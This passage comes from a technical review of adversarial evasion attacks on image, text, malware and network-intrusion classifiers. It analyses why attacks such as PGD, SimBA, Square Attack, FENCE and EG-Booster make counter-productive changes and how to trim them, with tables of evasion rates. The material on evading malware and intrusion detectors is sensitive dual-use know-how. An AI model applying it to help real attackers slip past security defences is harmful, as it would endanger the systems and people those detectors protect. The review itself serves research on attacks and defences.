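They also tested the idea by adding to PGD a penalty on interactions between blocks of a 16-by-16 grid. With the penalty, attacks built on DenseNet-201 fooled Inception-v4, which was not used to build them, on 63.0% of images instead of 37.6%. When they built the attack on three networks together, the penalty reduced its evasion rate on one of those three from 99.9% to 94.1%.

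This may explain why momentum helps attacks transfer even though it can keep an attack at a worse point. Wang and colleagues prove that a modified momentum attack, which averages all gradients so far, has smaller interactions than the ordinary multi-step attack. Old gradients make the perturbation fit the substitute less closely, which can help when the target is a different network.

There is some disagreement about why longer attacks transfer badly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes the iterative sign attack as strong on the model it was computed on but poor on others. Using ResNet-50 as the substitute, Tao and colleagues found that the attack's evasion rate on Inception-v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20. They attribute the fall to overshooting and oscillation. But the usual form of this attack sets the step size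 to ε divided by the number of steps, so more steps also mean smaller steps and less overshooting. With ten steps, the attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images, so a close fit to the substitute seems the more likely explanation. Tao and colleagues' remedy, which prevents each feature's step size from growing, raised the momentum attack's evasion rate on Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. However, it also used a base step size two to four times as large, so the gain may not come only from reduced oscillation.

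Networks can also respond to different features. *Season* (2026) argues that gradients mix texture and shape signals, and that the texture signals tend to dominate. Attacks that follow them transfer poorly to vision transformers, a type of image network that relies more on shape.

Zhang and colleagues offer another reason, which they assume from experience. Two networks may agree that a picture shows a cat but disagree about the second most likely class. Suppose the substitute's second choice is "dog" and the target's is "horse". A change that raises the score for "dog" by 0.5 and the score for "cat" by 0.2 increases the substitute's margin by 0.3. If the change has the same effects on the target and leaves "horse" unchanged, it lowers the target's margin by 0.2, as long as "horse" stays ahead of "dog".

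## Why do search-based and constrained attacks make counter-productive changes?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients has to guess which way to move each feature, estimate the direction from the model's outputs, or try changes and keep the ones that seem to work. All three methods let some counter-productive changes through. When the attacker needs a program or a network connection to keep working, a useful change may also require counter-productive ones. None of the studies below counted counter-productive changes, so the evidence comes from how each attack works, its evasion rate and simple arithmetic.

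### Changes made without asking the model

Amich and Eshete's attacks on CuckooTrace added features blindly. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, tested a more deliberate kind of blind attack on systems that detect malicious network traffic. They took records of malicious connections and moved each feature toward its average among benign ones:

new value = (1 − s) × original value + s × benign average

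The strength s runs from 0 to 1. The attack moved 23 of the 29 features and kept the other six, such as the protocol, fixed. It then corrected obviously impossible values, for instance by rounding packet counts to whole numbers, and it never queried the classifier.

If the margin is linear and w is a feature's weight toward "benign", moving that feature changes the margin by

s × w × (benign average − original value)

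Moving a feature toward the benign average hurts the attacker whenever the connection already looks more benign than average on that feature. For example, a classifier may treat a low packet count as a sign of benign traffic. If benign connections average ten packets and the malicious one has four, raising its count toward ten makes it look more malicious to the classifier.

In a linear model, the combined effect of all 23 changes would also be proportional to s. Apart from rounding, a connection that evaded the classifier at one strength would therefore evade it at every greater strength. The real classifiers behaved differently. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees, while RoBERTa is a language model that reads each record as text. Atif and Ali report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms and imply roughly the following evasion rates.

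| Strength s | Evasion rate, XGBoost | Evasion rate, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 13% |

At least 3,700 of the 15,000 malicious connections evaded XGBoost at a strength of 0.2 but not at 0.4. For these connections, the extra movement was counter-productive as a whole. Adding it one feature at a time, in any order, must lower the margin in at least one step.

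The study does not report effects by feature, so it can't show which features were responsible. Atif and Ali suggest that the records crossed the thresholds of different trees in different directions, but did not test this. The 15,000 records included only 8,350 distinct ones, so a few common records may account for much of the swing.

At full strength, the attack gave all the malicious connections the same values for the 23 features. XGBoost then labelled them all benign, but RoBERTa labelled them all attacks. An average of many benign connections may not resemble any real one, so moving the features toward that average was a poor way to evade RoBERTa.

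### Estimated gradients

An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate a slope by making a small change of size h to one feature:

estimated slope = (loss after the change − loss before it) / h

This takes one query per feature, plus one for the starting point. To save queries, the attacker can instead move all the features at once in random directions and combine the results, but each feature's estimate then picks up noise from all the others. For a linear model with 3,072 equally important features, and random moves drawn from a bell curve, the expected accuracy is:

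| Random directions tried | Share of signs estimated correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

In the experiments that deliberately made some signs wrong, attacks often succeeded with about 60% of the signs right. An attacker who pays for each query may therefore have little reason to make many more queries than in the first row, even though more than 40% of the changes would be counter-productive.

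More queries do not always help, because a decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. A tiny test change usually crosses none, so the estimated slope is zero. When it does cross one, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that raising a feature past 5.0 adds 0.1 to the margin and raising it past 5.2 subtracts 0.5. Starting from 4.995, a test change of 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 10, but an actual change of 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.4.

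*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) measured how much this matters on four security datasets. It compared ZOO, which estimates slopes one feature at a time, with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Each feature could move by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The last two columns show accuracy averaged over limits from 0 to 0.3.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before attack | Under ZOO | Under Square Attack |
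|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | Random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Phishing web pages | XGBoost | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic | Random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 18.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic | XGBoost | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT network traffic | Random forest | 99.8% | 67.9% | 48.2% |
| NF-ToN-IoT network traffic | XGBoost | 99.8% | 97.3% | 46.0% |
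| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | Random forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.7% | 43.8% |

ZOO barely affected XGBoost on three of the datasets. It did better against random forests, whose averaged outputs are smoother.

A shortage of queries can't explain ZOO's failure. On the phishing data, ZOO made 980 queries per record at each limit, while Square Attack made 150. XGBoost's average accuracy stayed at 97.0% when ZOO tested all 48 features instead of 12% of them, and at 92.0% when it took 200 steps instead of 20. On UNSW-NB15, testing all the features lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.2%, so some test changes must have crossed thresholds there.

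Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO's steps against XGBoost were essentially random. If so, about half of the changes that had any effect were probably counter-productive. But if the slope for a feature is exactly zero, a plain sign step leaves that feature unchanged, so ZOO could also have failed because it changed too few features.

Under both attacks, the features' SHAP values shifted. In a tree model, this can happen only if some feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO must have made some changes that affected individual trees. SHAP values also add up to the model's score, apart from a constant, so if the shifts were large and the score barely changed, shifts in opposite directions must have mostly cancelled out.

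The published figures can't confirm this. Rajhans and Khawarey recorded the absolute size of each shift, not its direction. Their summary index divides the shifts by their maximum, so it shows how early they occurred but not how large they were.

### Changes that passed a test

Some attacks test each change at full size instead of estimating slopes. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called SimBA, which picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by a fixed amount. If the probability of the true class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries lowering the value by the same amount, and if that fails too, it leaves the value unchanged. In a test on ImageNet photographs, at least one of the two directions lowered the true class's probability for 73% of the values.

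SimBA keeps a change only if it helps when made, as judged by a measure equivalent to the cross-entropy loss. A change can improve this measure while worsening the attack margin. Square Attack usually avoids this mismatch by testing the margin itself.

Even a change that raised the margin can become counter-productive after later changes. Suppose the margin starts at −1.0, change a raises it to −0.8, and change b then raises it to −0.6, so the attack keeps both. If b alone would have raised the margin from −1.0 to −0.3, removing a would now raise it by 0.3. SimBA will not detect this, because it never returns to a value it has already tried.

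Guo and colleagues chose this rule partly so that no two changes would cancel each other out. It prevents one change from undoing another in the image, but the network's response to one pixel can still depend on other pixels. They also found that the probability of the true class usually fell almost in proportion to the size of a change. This is some evidence against strong curvature along a single direction, but little evidence about how changes interact.

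Attacks can also make harmful changes when they test several features together. A second version of SimBA adds smooth waves of light and dark across the image instead of changing single pixels. For 98% of these waves, adding or subtracting the wave lowered the probability of the true class. But each wave changes pixels all over the image, and SimBA can keep a wave that helps overall even if some of its pixel changes hurt the attack when they are made.

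In untargeted attacks, the waves needed a median of 582 queries, compared with 944 for single pixels. In targeted attacks, however, the waves failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version succeeded on every image. This is probably because the attack used only broad waves, which can't make fine adjustments.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also tests pixels in groups, using a random search that changes one small square of the image at a time. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink as the search proceeds and that the attack uses the full permitted perturbation size at every step. Pixels that no accepted square has covered can therefore carry large changes that the attack has never tested separately.

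The size of the square limits how many pixels can be right. Consider a greyscale image and a linear model in which all pixels matter equally, but each is equally likely to need raising or lowering. If the attack moves a whole square in whichever direction works better, the average result is:

| Pixels in the square | Share moved in the right direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 100 | 54% |

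An attack that accepts only improvements would make 46 counter-productive changes per square of 100 independent pixels. The share of productive changes would be higher if neighbouring pixels tended to need the same change.

The same thing can happen with security data. Rajhans and Khawarey's version of Square Attack began by changing each feature with probability one half. On the phishing data, a typical early trial therefore changed about 24 features, and the attack accepted or rejected all of those changes together.

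### Genetic search

Genetic search evaluates even larger groups of changes. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) randomly changed malicious PDF files to find versions that kept their behaviour but that a classifier labelled benign. As *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes it, the search starts with many copies of a file, each altered by random insertions, deletions and swaps. It then gives each copy a fitness score based on the classifier's response and continues from the more promising ones.

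A harmful alteration can survive because the search scores each copy as a whole. A copy with alterations that contribute +0.6 and −0.2 to the margin scores higher than a copy whose only alteration contributes +0.3. The search then carries the harmful alteration into later generations along with the useful one.

Starting with more copies only partly solves this. Suppose there are 48 copies with ten random alterations each, and every alteration is equally likely to raise or lower the margin by the same amount. The chance that at least one copy has ten helpful alterations is about 5%. More often than not, the best copy has eight helpful alterations and two harmful ones.

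The search also stores successful sequences of alterations and reuses them to start attacks on other files. This saves time, but it copies any counter-productive alterations in those sequences, and an alteration that helped in one file may hurt in another.

The number of counter-productive changes left in an attack probably depends on how hard the classifier is to evade. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measured the shortest sequences of changes that produced evasive files. Against an ordinary neural network, one change was enough for 99.6% of files, which leaves no room for a counter-productive one, and two were enough for the rest. Against one hardened network, 15 changes were enough for only 63% of files, and the last files needed 43. These longer sequences leave much more room for counter-productive changes, but the study does not report the effect of each change.

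### Side effects of working changes

In the cases so far, the attacker could in principle have left out each harmful change, but this may be impossible if the altered object has to keep working. For example, adding a function call to a program may also require valid inputs and supporting code, which a classifier may record as further features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call these side-effect features in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019).

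Let x be the features of the original program, δ the perturbation the attacker wants and η the side effects. The classifier then sees

x + δ + η

Side effects may reduce the margin by which an attack evades the classifier, but the attack still succeeds if the reduction is smaller than the margin it would have had without them. Side effects may also increase the margin, because their direction doesn't depend on what the attacker wants.

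Suppose δ already gives the highest margin possible under the rules for changing features. The finished program must obey those rules too, so adding the side effects η can't raise the margin, and as a group they are either neutral or counter-productive. Pierazzi and colleagues make this point for attacks that aim for maximum confidence. With a weaker attack, the side effects can raise or lower the margin.

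They also prove two conditions for an attack on a real object:

- It is possible only if some permitted change to the features alone would evade the classifier.
- It is guaranteed if, in addition, the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values in a working object.

An attacker who meets both conditions can avoid side effects. Attackers can usually do this with images, where each pixel can change separately, but not with software. Of the 11 attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compared, those on images, audio and text had no side effects, and Xu, Qi and Evans's PDF attack had almost none. The attacks on JavaScript and Android apps had side effects.

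Pierazzi and colleagues tested their Android attack on two linear classifiers. The attack adds pieces of code from benign apps to malicious ones. Each piece contains a feature that the classifier associates with benign apps, but it also brings the code that this feature depends on. The attack discards pieces that look malicious overall despite the benign feature, but a piece it keeps can still contain several features that the classifier associates with malware.

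Although the classifiers are linear, the effect of a piece can depend on which features are already present, because a yes-or-no feature counts only once. Suppose one piece adds a wanted feature that raises the margin by 0.5 and another adds one that raises it by 0.6, but both require the same feature, which lowers it by 0.7. Added alone, the first piece lowers the margin by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.4 because the shared feature counts only once. A search that discards every piece with a negative total would miss this combination.

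The attack started with 5,330 malicious apps that the ordinary classifier detected and 4,108 that the hardened one detected. Every app that the code-editing software could process without an error evaded the classifier. These made up 73% to 90% of the apps, depending on the classifier and the surplus margin required. Evading the hardened classifier required more added features. The published counts do not separate helpful features from harmful ones, although in a linear model the sign of each feature's weight would distinguish them.

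Attacks on network traffic can have side effects too, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). The attacks that Rajhans and Khawarey tested ignored the links between features, so a real connection may be unable to produce some of the altered records.

### Features linked by arithmetic

Side effects can be easier to predict when the links between features are formulas. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a neural network that identifies malicious web domains from 89 features, 31 of which the attacker could change. Many of the features depend on each other. For example, the average number of connections per computer equals the total number of connections divided by the number of computers.

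FENCE groups linked features into families. At each step it finds the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, FENCE follows the gradient of one representative feature and then recalculates the others to keep the record consistent.

The features that FENCE recalculates can move in the wrong direction. Suppose only one computer contacts the domain, so the total and average numbers of connections are always equal, and each extra connection changes the margin by +0.1 through the total and −0.3 through the average. FENCE selects this family of features because the average has the larger gradient in magnitude. But it then follows the gradient of the family's representative, the total, and adds a connection. This raises both features and lowers the margin by 0.2.

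The published procedure checks that such a step stays within the size limit, but not that the margin rises. An attacker who can compute gradients could avoid this mistake without extra queries by summing the effects of all the linked features before choosing a direction. If the attacker can only add connections, the best choice here is to leave the family unchanged.

Chernikova and Oprea compared FENCE with several alternatives on 412 malicious domains. All the evasion rates below are for an L2 limit of 20.

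| Attack | Evasion rate | Records stay consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% | Yes |
| FENCE with randomly chosen features | 91.7% | Yes |
| FENCE with random features and random amounts | 57% | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | No |
| Carlini-Wagner, then repair of linked features | 0.5% | Yes |

Choosing features at random hurt the attack only a little. Choosing the amounts at random as well hurt it much more, probably in part because about half of the changes were then in the wrong direction.

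The last two rows are the most direct evidence that forced changes can be counter-productive. The Carlini-Wagner attack evaded the classifier on about 400 domains, but only two of them still evaded it after the repairs. In one record, the attack had raised the total number of connections from 15 to about 234 and the average from 15 to about 60. Only one computer had contacted the domain, so the average should have equaled the total, and a repair would have had to raise it to about 234.

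In nearly all of these cases, the repairs as a group seem to have pushed the margin back below zero. A small reduction could have been enough, because the objective in this version of the Carlini-Wagner attack does not reward a surplus margin. Some repaired records may also have failed because they exceeded the size limit.

FENCE changed only four features on average, while the Carlini-Wagner attack changed almost all of them. An attacker can therefore succeed without changing dozens of features and then repairing the links between them. The lower count doesn't show that a smaller share of FENCE's changes were counter-productive.

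### What more queries can prevent

Extra queries would prevent some of these harmful changes, but not all of them.

| Source of the harmful change | Would more queries help? |
|---|---|
| Moving features blindly | Yes, by testing each move first |
| Noisy slope estimates | Yes, by averaging over more samples |
| Flat outputs of decision trees | Only if the attacker tests larger moves |
| A kept change that later becomes harmful | Yes, by testing it again |
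| A harmful change in an accepted group | Yes, by testing smaller groups |
| A harmful alteration in a genetic search | Yes, but the attacker must also check that the file still works |
| A side effect the object needs | No, unless the attacker finds another way to make the wanted change |

For Atif and Ali's blind attack, testing each of the 23 moves separately would take 24 queries per record, plus further tests as other changes accumulated. The attacker could also undo harmful changes after the attack has succeeded.

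When a change has side effects, an attacker can learn from queries only whether the change and everything it requires are worth making together. That result may not hold for the next program. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that adding the same code to two programs can produce different side effects, and that attackers generally can't calculate these in advance.

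## Can counter-productive changes be removed or avoided, and what is gained?

An attacker can remove counter-productive changes by undoing changes one at a time and keeping each removal that leaves the input misclassified. Several published attacks do this, and others choose features so that fewer such changes arise. The clearest gain is fewer changed features. The evidence that removal also makes attacks succeed more often is weak and comes mainly from one method, EG-Booster. All of this evidence comes from work on building better attacks, and none of the experiments separates counter-productive changes from other removable ones.

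The attacker's gain depends on whether the attack had already succeeded. If it had, removing counter-productive changes cannot raise the evasion rate, but it reduces the perturbation's L0 and L2 size. For example, if all the changes are equally large, undoing half of them cuts the L2 size by 29%. The L-infinity size falls only if the attacker undoes every change of the largest size. If the attack had failed, undoing a counter-productive change raises the margin and may turn the failure into a success. Under an L2 limit, it also leaves room for larger changes to other features. An L-infinity limit applies to each feature separately, so undoing one change leaves no extra room for the others.

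### How EG-Booster works

In their 2021 guided attacks, Amich and Eshete used explanations to choose features before attacking. EG-Booster instead edits the output of another attack. It uses SHAP to explain the original image, which gives each pixel value a positive or negative weight toward the true class, and then works in two stages:

- **Removal.** It resets every feature with a negative weight to its original value, one at a time. If the attack had succeeded and a reset makes the classifier correct again, EG-Booster puts that change back.
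- **Addition.** If the classifier still gives the right label, EG-Booster adds a random change to each feature with a positive weight. It shrinks any change that would exceed the size limit, and gives up on that feature after a set number of tries. It stops as soon as the label is wrong.

Amich and Eshete tested it on up to 10,000 images per attack, with a size limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below is the number of changes added minus the number removed, as a share of the changes the attack originally made.

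| Network | Attack | Limit | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | Net change in altered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single sign step | L-infinity | 28.2% | 89.7% | +14% |
| MNIST | Repeated sign steps | L-infinity | 49.9% | 89.1% | +14% |
| MNIST | Sign steps with momentum | L-infinity | 41.3% | 79.1% | −5% |
| MNIST | PGD | L-infinity | 55.1% | 88.7% | −4% |
| MNIST | PGD | L2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | −5% |
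| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 99.1% | 99.7% | −15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Single gradient step | L2 | 22.4% | 30.1% | −49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Single sign step | L-infinity | 83.0% | 87.5% | −50% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | L2 | 22.5% | 31.1% | −48% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | L-infinity | 91.1% | 92.3% | −51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 99.2% | 99.2% | −52% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 14.0% | 28.9% | −36% |

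On a second CIFAR-10 network, hardened by adversarial training, the evasion rate rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points and the number of altered features fell by 41% to 51%.

### What do the removals show?

Amich and Eshete conclude that the original attacks made many unnecessary changes. That is reasonable for the attacks that succeeded, but the changes EG-Booster removed may not have been counter-productive, because it checks only the label.

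Suppose the margin is linear and starts at −5, and an attack makes 1,000 changes that each raise it by 0.01. The final margin is +5. The attacker can undo 499 of these changes, almost half, although every one of them helped. If the attack had stopped after 510 changes, with a margin of +0.1, the attacker could undo only nine. More generally, an attacker can undo a set of changes in a linear model as long as

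total effect of the helpful changes undone < surplus margin + total harm of the counter-productive changes undone

Undoing a counter-productive change makes it possible to undo more of the helpful ones. How many changes can be removed depends heavily on how far the attack overshot the decision boundary, and some of these attacks probably overshot it by a long way. Doldo and colleagues point out that standard versions of PGD run all their steps even after the label has changed.

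Five of the six figures for CIFAR-10 also lie between −48% and −52%, although the attacks are very different. If SHAP gives about half of the pixel values a negative weight and almost every removal is accepted, the result will be close to −50% whatever the attack did. The figures may therefore depend more on the SHAP explanations than on the attacks.

EG-Booster never checks many of its removals. When the original attack has failed, it resets every feature with a negative weight and counts the change as removed. The single gradient step on CIFAR-10 failed on 78% of images, and 70% of images were still classified correctly after EG-Booster was applied. Most of the "non-consequential" changes reported for this attack therefore came from attacks that failed both with and without EG-Booster.

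The count is also rough. As printed, the procedure counts a removal whenever it resets a feature with a negative weight, even if the attack had not changed that feature. It also counts an addition when it alters a feature the attack had already changed. The first problem should matter little for sign attacks on CIFAR-10, which change almost every value, but it could matter on MNIST, where many black pixels cannot get any darker.

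The Carlini-Wagner result on CIFAR-10 is the most informative. That attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, so EG-Booster checked nearly all of the removals, and it undid about half of the changes. The attack is designed to find small perturbations, which normally leave little surplus margin. If the surplus was small, the removed changes had little net effect on the margin, and some of them may well have been counter-productive. But the attack can be set to require extra surplus, and the paper's list of attack settings omits Carlini-Wagner, so the surplus may not have been small.

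Recording the margin after each reset would have settled the matter, with no extra queries in a setting where the model returns its scores.

### What do the higher evasion rates show?

It is unclear how much of the increase from 28.2% to 89.7% on MNIST came from undoing counter-productive changes. EG-Booster first removes these changes, then adds new ones only if the image is still classified correctly. The number of failed attacks that succeeded after the removals alone would directly measure how often counter-productive changes had spoiled an attack, but Amich and Eshete report only the final rate.

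Much of EG-Booster's gain probably comes from the changes it adds. On MNIST, these give a failed attack up to several hundred more chances to succeed, and a single wrong label counts as success. EG-Booster uses the explanation to choose which features to change, but it changes them randomly and keeps the changes without checking whether they raise the margin. It can therefore add new counter-productive changes while removing old ones.

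The experiments did not control for this extra searching. A fair control would undo and add the same number of changes at randomly chosen features, with the same number of queries. Without one, we cannot tell from the results whether the explanations helped. Amich and Eshete repeated EG-Booster up to ten times on 1,000 images and found that the network gave almost exactly the same labels each time. The outcome is therefore repeatable, but a method that chose features at random might be just as repeatable.

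The original attacks also look too weak. On MNIST, PGD succeeded on 99.8% of images with an L2 limit of 0.3 but on only 55.1% with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. No single feature change can exceed the L2 size of the whole perturbation, so every perturbation allowed by the L2 limit is also allowed by the L-infinity limit, and the L-infinity attack should have succeeded at least as often. Either it missed solutions on at least 44% of the images, or the two limits were measured on different scales. The listed step parameter for PGD is 0.5, which is larger than the limit, so poor settings may be the cause.

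Other studies got much better results under similar or stricter limits:

- Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter fooled an ordinary MNIST network on every image at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, without using gradients. EG-Booster's best result at that limit was 89.7%.
- In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, PGD fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.8% to 100% of images with its two best gradient estimates, at a limit of 8/255. Amich and Eshete's PGD reached 91.1% with a limit almost ten times as large.

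These networks had different designs, so the comparisons are only approximate. HopSkipJump's 14.0% evasion rate on CIFAR-10 is also odd, because the network misclassified 13.6% of the test images before any attack. If the evasion rate includes those images, HopSkipJump fooled the network on almost none of the others.

The gains were small wherever the original attack was strong. EG-Booster raised PGD's success rate under the L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 percentage points and did not change Carlini-Wagner's. This was partly inevitable, because an attack that already succeeds on 99% of images has little room to improve. On the current evidence, EG-Booster can improve a poorly tuned attack, but better settings might achieve the same result with less computation.

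### Trimming a successful attack

Other methods remove changes only after the attack has succeeded. They differ mainly in the order they try the removals and when they stop.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes unneeded word changes from attacks on text classifiers that reveal only a label. It first replaces random words with synonyms until the label is wrong. It then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that makes the text most similar in meaning to the original while keeping it misclassified. When it can restore no more words, it looks for closer synonyms for those still replaced.

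The table shows the share of words changed in attacks on one network, with and without the restoring step.

| Dataset | After random replacement | Full attack without restoring | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 39.2% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| AG's News | 43.5% | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| Yahoo | 32.1% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 38.6% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 31.0% | 17.2% | 3.3% |

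All the versions had the same evasion rate, because the random replacement determines it. The comparison therefore isolates the reduction in the number of changes, which was largest for the long IMDB reviews. Even without the restoring step, the attack leaves out some unneeded changes, because its search for closer synonyms starts from the original text and inserts only as many replacements as it needs.

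If words are restored until no single one can be restored without the attack failing, none of the remaining changes can be counter-productive in the context of the finished attack. Undoing any of them would bring the margin to zero or below, so each must have a leave-one-out effect at least as large as the margin. EG-Booster's single pass doesn't guarantee this, because it never tests features with positive weights and a change it keeps early on may become removable later.

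Even with this guarantee, the trimmed attack may not be the smallest possible. Suppose the margin starts at −1, change a raises it by 1.1, and changes b and c raise it by 0.6 each. With all three, the margin is +1.3. If the attacker undoes change a first, b and c are both needed, even though a alone would have been enough.

The attack on spiking networks tries to remove counter-productive pixel flips. It ranks the flips by the effect it measured when it made each one, then uses a binary search through that list to undo the weakest first. On one dataset, this cut the median number of changed pixels from 389.5 to 351.5 and the mean from 568 to 521. The evasion rate rose from 75% to 78%. Since undoing flips cannot turn a failed attack into a successful one, the rate probably counts only attacks that changed fewer than 800 pixels as successes, a limit that appears elsewhere in the paper.

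The reduction of about a tenth is modest, partly because the attack had already rejected flips that were counter-productive when it tested them. The ranking may also be out of date by the end, because the effect of each flip depends on the others. The binary search stops at one cut-off point, so a counter-productive flip further down the list can remain.

In malware, an attacker may have to undo a whole modification of the file instead of one feature. *MAB-Malware* (2020) describes a minimiser that removes the modifications an evasive file does not need to evade the classifier. It also tries to replace a large modification with a smaller one that alters only some of the same features. This can remove side effects that an attacker could not undo separately, and the changed features that remain help a defender see why the file evaded the classifier.

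### Rerunning an attack on fewer pixels

Instead of undoing changes in a finished attack, an attacker can use it to find the most important pixels and then attack again using only those. Xu and colleagues did this with 5,000 images. They ranked the regions of each perturbation by the sum of their effects on the true class and the target, and excluded the weakest regions, which together accounted for about 30% of the total. Then they ran the same attack again on the remaining pixels. These are the results for one of their two networks:

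| Attack | Values changed, before and after | L2 size, before and after | Largest change, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps | 266,031 → 61,055 | 2.63 → 1.87 | 0.017 → 0.035 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,117 → 21,103 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.028 → 0.029 |
| EAD, which penalises the L2 size and the sum of the changes | 66,584 → 20,147 | 1.52 → 1.23 | 0.234 → 0.096 |
| Str-attack, which favours changes in a few groups of pixels | 30,823 → 18,744 | 1.25 → 1.13 | 0.105 → 0.087 |

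The restricted sign attack still succeeded on 96.7% of images, and the other three succeeded on all of them. The number of changed values fell by 39% to 92%.

Xu and colleagues say that the attacks achieved this without becoming larger, but their figures only partly support that. The largest single change in the sign attack doubled, and the L2 size of the Carlini-Wagner attack rose by 4%. For EAD, the L2 size fell, but the sum of the changes rose from 42.6 to 63.3.

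This pattern makes sense given what each attack minimises. Restricting an attack to fewer pixels cannot improve the best possible value of its objective, because the unrestricted attack could have changed only those pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attack already minimises the L2 size, so the restriction could do little to reduce it further. The sign attack changes every pixel by a similar amount, so its L2 size fell when it could no longer change the unimportant ones.

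The excluded regions probably included most of the counter-productive ones, because replacing negative effects with a tiny positive constant put regions that hurt the attack on both counts at the bottom of the ranking. But many regions that helped a little were also at the bottom. The second attack could also enlarge the changes it kept, so the experiment shows that an attacker can do without the excluded pixels, but it doesn't show that changing them hurt the attack.

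A cruder restriction made one attack much worse. Xu and colleagues allowed a targeted attack to change only the part of a picture that the network relied on most to recognise the true class, a flatworm. The attack still achieved its target class, "knot", but the largest L2 size of any region's perturbation rose from 0.25 to 1.2. The unrestricted attack had also changed other parts of the picture to raise the target's score, which the restricted attack could not do.

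This is only one picture, but it suggests that avoiding every feature that does not support the true class is risky. EG-Booster follows a similar rule. The risk is smaller in the untargeted attacks it was built for, because any wrong class counts as success, but EG-Booster can still skip a feature whose change would raise the score of the leading wrong class.

### Attacks that avoid harmful changes

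The saliency-map attack, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), is an early attack with an explicit rule against harmful changes. It is a targeted attack that alters only a few features. At each step it computes how quickly every class's score changes with every feature. A 2018 survey, *Adversarial Examples*, explains that the attack refuses to raise a feature if either of the following is true:

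- Raising it would lower the target's score.
- Raising it would increase the total score of all the other classes.

The method ranks the features that pass by multiplying the slope of the target class's score by the size of the combined slope for the other classes. It can also reverse the rule to find features to lower.

The rule does not exclude every counter-productive change, because it uses the total change in the non-target classes' scores rather than the change in the highest one. Suppose that raising a feature by one unit increases the target's score by 0.1 and the true class's score by 0.5, and lowers the remaining classes' scores by a total of 0.8. The feature passes because the non-target scores fall by 0.3 in total, but if the true class has the highest of those scores, the targeted margin falls by 0.4. The rule can also reject helpful changes. If the target's score rises by 0.5,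 the true class's score falls by 0.1 and the remaining scores rise by a total of 0.3, the feature fails, although it would raise the margin by 0.6 as long as the true class still has the highest non-target score.

The choice of scores also matters. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* explains that the original attack used logits, while Carlini and Wagner's version used probabilities. Because probabilities add up to one, any change that raises the target class's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount, so the conditions of raising the target and lowering the others become the same.

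The slopes also apply only to small changes from the current image. Xu and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring how pixels affect each other and for treating the colour channels separately. Even so, the 2017 survey reports a 97% success rate with an average of 4.02% of the features changed. According to both surveys, the attack requires a lot of computation.

Newer sparse attacks try to minimize the number of changes directly. A perturbation with the smallest possible L0 size has no removable changes, so none of its changes are counter-productive in the context of the finished attack. Finding such a perturbation is intractable in general, so practical attacks only approximate it.

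Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed features with a smooth function that has usable gradients:

approximate count = sum over features of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.3 adds about 0.99 to the count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack minimises

max(−margin, 0) + (1 if the label is still correct) + approximate count / number of features

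Once the input is misclassified, the first two terms are zero, and the attack only tries to reduce the number of changes. If the classifier then labels the input correctly again, the attack goes back to raising the margin. After each step, it resets every change smaller than a threshold. It raises this threshold while the attack is succeeding and lowers it otherwise. Without the resets, the attack altered every feature slightly.

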